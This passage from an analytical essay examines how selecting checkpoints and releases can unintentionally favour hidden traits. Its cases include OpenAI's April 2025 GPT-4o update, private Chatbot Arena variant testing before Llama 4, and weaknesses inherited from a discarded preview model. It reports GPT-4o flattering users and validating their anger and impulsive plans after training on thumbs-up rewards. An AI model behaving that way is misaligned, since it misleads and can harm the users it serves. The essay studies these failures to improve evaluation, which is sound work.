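The choice of seed may have mattered more. Before the final run, the developers compared their new data mix with a control, using two seeds. The average chat scores were almost equal, at 39.7 for the new mix and 39.2 for the control. With seed 7 the new mix scored 4.3 points below the control, so if these are simple averages, it scored about 5 points above with seed 19. The final run continued from the seed-19 trial and inherited whatever was peculiar to it. The difference between the seeds may still be mostly noise, since the language model that graded chat rated 57 of one checkpoint's 100 replies usable on one pass and 46, 49 and 52 of them on three others.

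After choosing the step 700 checkpoint, the developers had a language model compare its answers with those of two earlier candidates on 100 prompts held out from every model. They had decided beforehand that the checkpoint must clearly beat both. It beat the model from their public preview by a net 30 percentage points, but led the other candidate by only 3, with a 95 percent interval from −12.5 to +18.5. They released it anyway, and list this decision among five departures from their plans.

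*Agaram 2.5B* also includes a chart of which decisions each set of test questions influenced, so readers can tell which scores selection may have inflated. The selection rule covered users in crisis but set no separate requirement for refusing harmful requests, which the developers describe as an open problem in the released model.

*PragReST*'s procedure left no room for personal judgement, even in ties, which went to the later step. The researchers wanted to avoid picking a favourite by hand, and they did not use the paper's public benchmarks to make the choice.

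A fixed procedure can still select for the wrong thing. The original model, before this training, graded the answers. When two of the researchers graded 100 answers, they agreed with it on 80 and rejected 22 percent of the answers it had accepted. Training therefore sometimes rewarded wrong answers that the grader accepted, and the choice of checkpoint favoured them again. A different grader would have made different mistakes, so it would have rejected some of these answers.

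The researchers also tested the finished models on courtroom cross-examinations. For the model with 8 billion weights, the correlation with human judgements of how much each answer helped the witness's side fell from 0.132 before training to 0.051 afterwards. The comparison covers only the chosen checkpoint and the original model, so we can't tell whether training caused the fall or neighbouring checkpoints would have done better.

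Neighbouring checkpoints can differ in this way. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture and then to correct its own attempt. The share of programs that ran rose fairly steadily during training, while the quality of the corrections went up and down. They chose checkpoint 100 of 125 using a set of 150 examples, and that choice also determined how well the tested model corrects itself.

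### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

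OpenAI makes such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

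Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose five changes each raise flattery by 0.4 standard deviations, too little to notice in separate tests. If the effects add up, the combined model will be two standard deviations above where it started. A single update can therefore produce a shift that would take several generations of choosing among finished models, because the developer combines every change that did well.

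OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Not reported |
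| A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), commenting on the longer account, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

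Two New York Times reporters gave a different version in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). They had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary of their report, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version that OpenAI called HH became the favourite in the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

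The accounts differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some experts worried more about tone and style. The newspaper reports that a team identified the fault but lost the argument. Neither account is conclusive, because OpenAI had a reputation to protect and the newspaper relied partly on people's memories.

By OpenAI's account, the company selected a flattering model mostly without knowing it, though it had a hint. The newspaper's account is that one team foresaw the flattery and others accepted it for the sake of the A/B results. Bratman's test would help show whether anyone wanted the flattery. If the people who approved the launch would have been equally happy with a version of HH that brought users back just as often without flattering them, they did not intend the flattery.

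### Training and release in the GPT-4o case

The update flattered users because of how it was trained, and it reached them because OpenAI decided to launch it. If OpenAI had rejected the update, users would have kept the previous version, but the rejected model would still have had a tendency to flatter users. Training the next update with the same rewards would probably have produced the same tendency.

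Selection would have contributed more if HH was one of several new versions. Suppose there were five, and the tendency to bring users back had a correlation of 0.4 with flattery. Choosing the version that brought the most users back would then add an expected 0.47 standard deviations of flattery to what training had produced. The Decoder's summary suggests that there were other candidates, but it doesn't report how much they flattered users, so we can't estimate what the choice of HH contributed.

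OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training and looked at them again in A/B tests, along with preferences and usage. As in *PragReST*, the tests used much the same signal as the training, so they were unlikely to reveal problems caused by training on that signal. Passing the tests could even make it more likely that an update was flawed. If one update in ten is too flattering, and 60 percent of sound updates and 90 percent of flattering ones pass, then 14 percent of the updates that pass are too flattering.

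If users preferred the update because it flattered them, the A/B test selected for flattery, and a better criterion would help. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which makes this plausible. But the update also differed in other ways, and users may have liked those instead. OpenAI could test this by giving users two versions that differ in flattery and little else.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues more broadly that a company that releases an update only if its metrics improve selects repeatedly for retention, because such tests usually favour whatever keeps users coming back. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It describes its fine-tuning as starting from a pretrained model, which suggests that successful changes to rewards and data pass from one update to the next even if the fine-tuned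 weights do not. A trait could build up if each successful change pushed it slightly further. The two accounts don't show that this happened before April 2025.

OpenAI also states that the evaluations that could block a launch at that time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was extending its tests for hallucination and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. Sycophancy evaluations would not necessarily have caught the mentions of goblins that spread from GPT-5.1 onwards, because a model can mention goblins without being sycophantic.

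### Private testing before Llama 4

Many developers use the public website Chatbot Arena to compare models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the best result.

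Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta tested its variants in March, just before it released Llama 4. Another 16 variants on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

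Picking the best of many scores raises the published score even if the variants are identical. To show this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so a gap of this size is not unusual. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a slightly larger gap than chance would usually produce.

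A margin of error of about 20 points corresponds to a standard error of roughly 11. By the formula for the expected maximum, the best of 27 independent draws is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If a company's 27 variants were identical copies, the luckiest would therefore score about 22 points too high on average. Publishing that score would mislead people about the model's quality but would not change its behaviour, because all the copies are the same.

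If the variants really differ in how much voters like them, the choice changes the model too. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top-scoring variant of 27 would be about 35 points better than average, and its published score would exceed its true score by another 11. Any trait that correlates at 0.4 with the true score would be expected to shift by 0.70 standard deviations. New votes after release would remove the 11 points of luck but would not reverse that shift.

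Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their own simulation. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. If 20 variants gain 50 points and the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, 10 variants should gain about 41.

The site's operators rejected the criticism. Ion Stoica, a founder, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The operators also argued that a developer who submits more models for testing isn't treating the others unfairly. This responds to the charge of favouritism, but the best of many noisy scores is still too high on average, even when every developer may submit as many models as it likes.

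Llama 4 is a poor example of private testing changing what users received. Meta placed an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on the public leaderboard and released a different version for download, so people who downloaded the model may not have received the traits that voters favoured. Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but had no access to their final scores, so their study can't show how the variants differed or what Meta did with the results.

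Private testing can also influence training, because companies can collect the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of data from the site, and raising its share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on a similar test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. To outsiders, a model trained on such data could look much like one that a company picked from many variants for its appeal to voters.

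According to the study, a company near the end of development typically has several variants with similar overall results, each better at different tasks. It may then release the one with a clear lead on a leaderboard of this kind. When the variants are otherwise close, even a weak preference among voters can determine which dispositions users get.

### What later models keep from a discarded one

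A new model can inherit traits from a withdrawn or shelved one if the developer reuses the old model's pretrained weights, data or rewards. Whether it inherits the problem depends on which of these caused it. Reusing the pretrained weights could pass on a great deal, since models built on the same pretraining run in the jailbreak study refused nearly the same harmful requests. A developer who shelves a model after an alignment test and fine-tunes the same pretrained model again might therefore recreate many of the shelved model's peculiarities. But the paired models in that study were fine-tuned on the same examples in a different order, and new examples or rewards could change the model much more.

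In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI blamed changes it made after pretraining. Restoring the previous version took the flattering model out of use but did not correct the rewards. OpenAI said in its first account that it was revising how it collected and used feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That revision matters more for later models than the withdrawal does. If OpenAI kept the ratings users gave while the update was live, a future model could also learn from their approval of flattering answers.

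The Tamil project's developers opened an earlier chat model to the public for four days in October 2026, and about two thirds of its replies in the first two days failed. They tried to repair it by further training, but no repaired checkpoint met their requirements. They then went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it again with a new mix of data, so the released model inherited nothing from the earlier model's fine-tuned weights.

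The developers discarded the preview model's weights, but the released model still has a similar weakness. The preview model accepted a user's false claim that it had 70 billion weights, and the released model accepts a false claim that it has already said it is Gemma. Both models came from the same pretrained weights, and the released model's training data included some examples that the developers had written for the preview model. The weakness may have come from either source, or it may be common in models of this size.

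A discarded model's answers can also enter later training data without teaching the next model to repeat them. After the preview, the developers wrote some training examples that each contained one of the preview model's wrong replies, an objection from the user and a corrected reply. Only the corrected reply counted in training, so the next model was not trained to produce the wrong one.

### The missing candidates

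These records show that developers use very different criteria and sometimes override them. They provide little evidence about correlated responses, because hardly any describe the dispositions of the rejected candidates. Shi and Chen published scores for the four checkpoints they rejected, but the scores measure only how well those checkpoints shorten code. OpenAI's two accounts contain no scores for the update or any alternative.

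The recorded cases are also unlikely to be typical. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision because users had noticed the flattery. If a company's choice made a model slightly more flattering and nobody noticed, the company would have no reason to write about it. Public cases therefore tend to involve large, visible faults, which can make selection look more harmful than it usually is. The records also leave out small shifts that could matter if they built up over a lineage.

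Developers could collect better evidence with little extra effort by keeping the candidates they reject and testing them, along with the chosen one, for a few dispositions that played no part in the decision. Graders should not know which candidate was chosen.

A single project would rarely have enough candidates to detect a correlation of 0.4 between its selection criterion and another trait, but several projects could combine their results. Twelve projects with five independent runs each would allow 48 comparisons within projects, about the number needed. This would work only if the projects measured the same disposition and the correlation was similar in all of them. Five checkpoints from one run would provide much less evidence than five separate runs.
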